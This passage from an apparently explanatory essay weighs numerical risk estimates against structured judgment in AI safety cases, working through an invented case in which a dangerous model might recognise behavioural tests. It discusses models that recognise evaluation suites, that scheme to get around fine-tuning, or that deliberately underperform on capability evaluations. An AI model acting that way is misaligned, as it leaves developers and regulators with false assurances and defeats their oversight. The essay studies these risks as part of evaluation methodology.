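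The experiment could also justify work on a better activation test. A test that caught 90% of models that recognise the suite would put the probability of danger between 0.05% and 0.3% over the same range of recognition chances. These figures assume that models trained to recognise tests resemble models that learned to do so by themselves.

### Reporting the result

A report that gave only "0.75%" would hide most of what the developer learned. A more useful summary could read:

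The estimated probability of danger is 0.75%, with a range of 0.25% to 2.8%. The range depends on how often a dangerous model would recognise the behavioural tests, and on whether the activation test still works on a model that recognises them. The estimate uses a 10% prior for propensity in a capable model. A 20% prior would slightly more than double all three figures. The most useful next step is to run the activation test on positive controls that recognise the behavioural tests.

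The range comes from trying different assumptions, not from sampling, so it is not a confidence interval. It leaves out uncertainty about the priors. If the propensity prior also varied from 5% to 20%, the range would be 0.1% to 6%. Stating the prior separately lets a regulator who disagrees with it substitute another.

Suppose the developer had decided before testing not to release a model with more than a 1% probability of danger. The central estimate, 0.75%, is below that limit, but the top of the range, 2.8%, is above it. The EU's Code of Practice requires a safety margin for uncertainties such as weak elicitation, and Ziosi and colleagues report that companies often leave one out. With a margin, the developer would compare the limit with a figure nearer 2.8% than 0.75%, and would then have to delay the release, improve the activation test or reduce the model's opportunity to cause harm.

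### The objection of false precision

A critic could say that the developer's precise figure rests on a series of guesses. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical risk scores can compress uncertainty and create a "false sense of precision". They list how to combine evaluations, usage data, incident reports and uplift studies as an open problem. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases, says that many quantitative methods from other industries will probably struggle with AI systems, but that some techniques should transfer.

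Safety engineers have similar doubts about putting numbers on their confidence in a safety case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) cites interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and one positively. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce qualitative evidence to a single number. The paper also cites a review by Graydon and Holloway, which found that some of these methods can give implausible results and that their proponents usually illustrate them with examples instead of testing them.

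Barrett and colleagues then tried a method called Assurance 2.0 on part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The argument had seven components, all of which had to hold. If doubts about the components were independent, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% confidence in the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues thought that level would be very hard to achieve. If the components always held or failed together, 95% confidence in each would be enough. Assuming independence can therefore make a safety case look too weak, whereas in the invented case it makes the evidence of safety look too strong.

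Their paper also contains an example of how a precise figure can mislead. They asked 50 instances of the language model GPT-4o-mini to play different experts and estimate how likely various doubts were to be correct. The panel gave a 19% probability, plus or minus 5 points, to the doubt that models might scheme and get around fine-tuning. The 5 points measure how much the answer varied across ten runs of the panel, so they do not cover mistakes that every instance of GPT-4o-mini would make. The method had done well on 100 forecasting questions with known answers, but those questions were not about AI safety.

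### What structured judgment would say

The alternative is a structured judgment without an overall score. In Srivastava's proposed framework, an assessor marks each claim about a system as supported, refuted, unresolved or not applicable. The assessor states the remaining risk as an upper bound or explicitly declines to estimate it.

In the invented case, the crucial claim is that the model will not enter networks without permission. An assessor would probably mark this claim unresolved, because all the evidence for it might fail together. The framework does not allow unrestricted deployment while a claim about such a serious harm is unresolved. It would allow a restricted release if a safeguard outside the model prevented the harm and the developer had evidence that it worked.

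This is a sensible answer that the developer could reach without inventing a prior. The calculation also supports it. If blocking access to outside networks cut the probability of opportunity from 50% to 5%, the probability of danger would fall from 0.75% to about 0.07%. Even the highest estimate in the recognition table would fall from 2.8% to 0.28%.

But the status would be "unresolved" whether the probability of danger was 0.25% or 2.8%. The developer also couldn't tell from this status that testing the activation method on the right positive controls is far more useful than running another behavioural test.

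### The reply

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, argue that numbers make it easier to find mistakes. If a model of cyber risk predicts a tenfold increase in damage and none appears, the modelers have to review it. A prediction that damage will increase "significantly" is much harder to refute. With numbers, a developer can also see where experts disagree and which uncertainties affect the result most, and so decide what to measure next.

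Murray and colleagues expect shared errors to dominate such an analysis. Their risk models assume that capability evaluations are accurate. They think that if they included the chance that testers fail to bring out an AI model's abilities, or that the model deliberately underperforms, this common cause would matter more than any other parameter. They admit that their method also leaves out some dependence, such as more attackers making attempts when attacks are more likely to succeed.

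A reviewer who reads eight results and describes the risk in words, as "very low", has still combined the evidence and given each result some weight. But nobody can tell whether the reviewer counted the four clean behavioural tests as four pieces of evidence or as little more than one.

The critics are right that 0.75% deserves little trust as an absolute figure. Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, say much the same about the probabilities from their own method and recommend using them only for comparisons. The invented case supports that advice, because a developer can be confident that multiplying was a serious mistake while still being unsure of the probability of danger. Plain multiplication understates danger by a factor of about seven whether the propensity prior is 5%, 10% or 20%, and the probability of opportunity doesn't affect that factor. The factor does depend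 on the chance of recognition, falling from 15 to 2.5 as that chance rises from 0.1 to 0.6.

Barrett and colleagues reach a similar position. They found it hard to get credible numbers, but they still recommend assessing confidence systematically because doing so produces better safety cases.

The argument that numbers allow correction is weaker for rare and severe harms. Cyber damage occurs every year, so a bad forecast can show up in the data. But as Bowkis and colleagues point out, a developer might discover only after deployment that its assessment of a misaligned model was too optimistic. A 0.75% estimate for one model would also be almost impossible to refute, because even if it were correct, there would usually be no disaster.

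The way a developer combines evidence is easier to test than its final estimate. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI agents on sets of correlated events whose outcomes are known. Developers could give their human assessors the same kind of test, to see whether they recognise when several results provide little more evidence than one.
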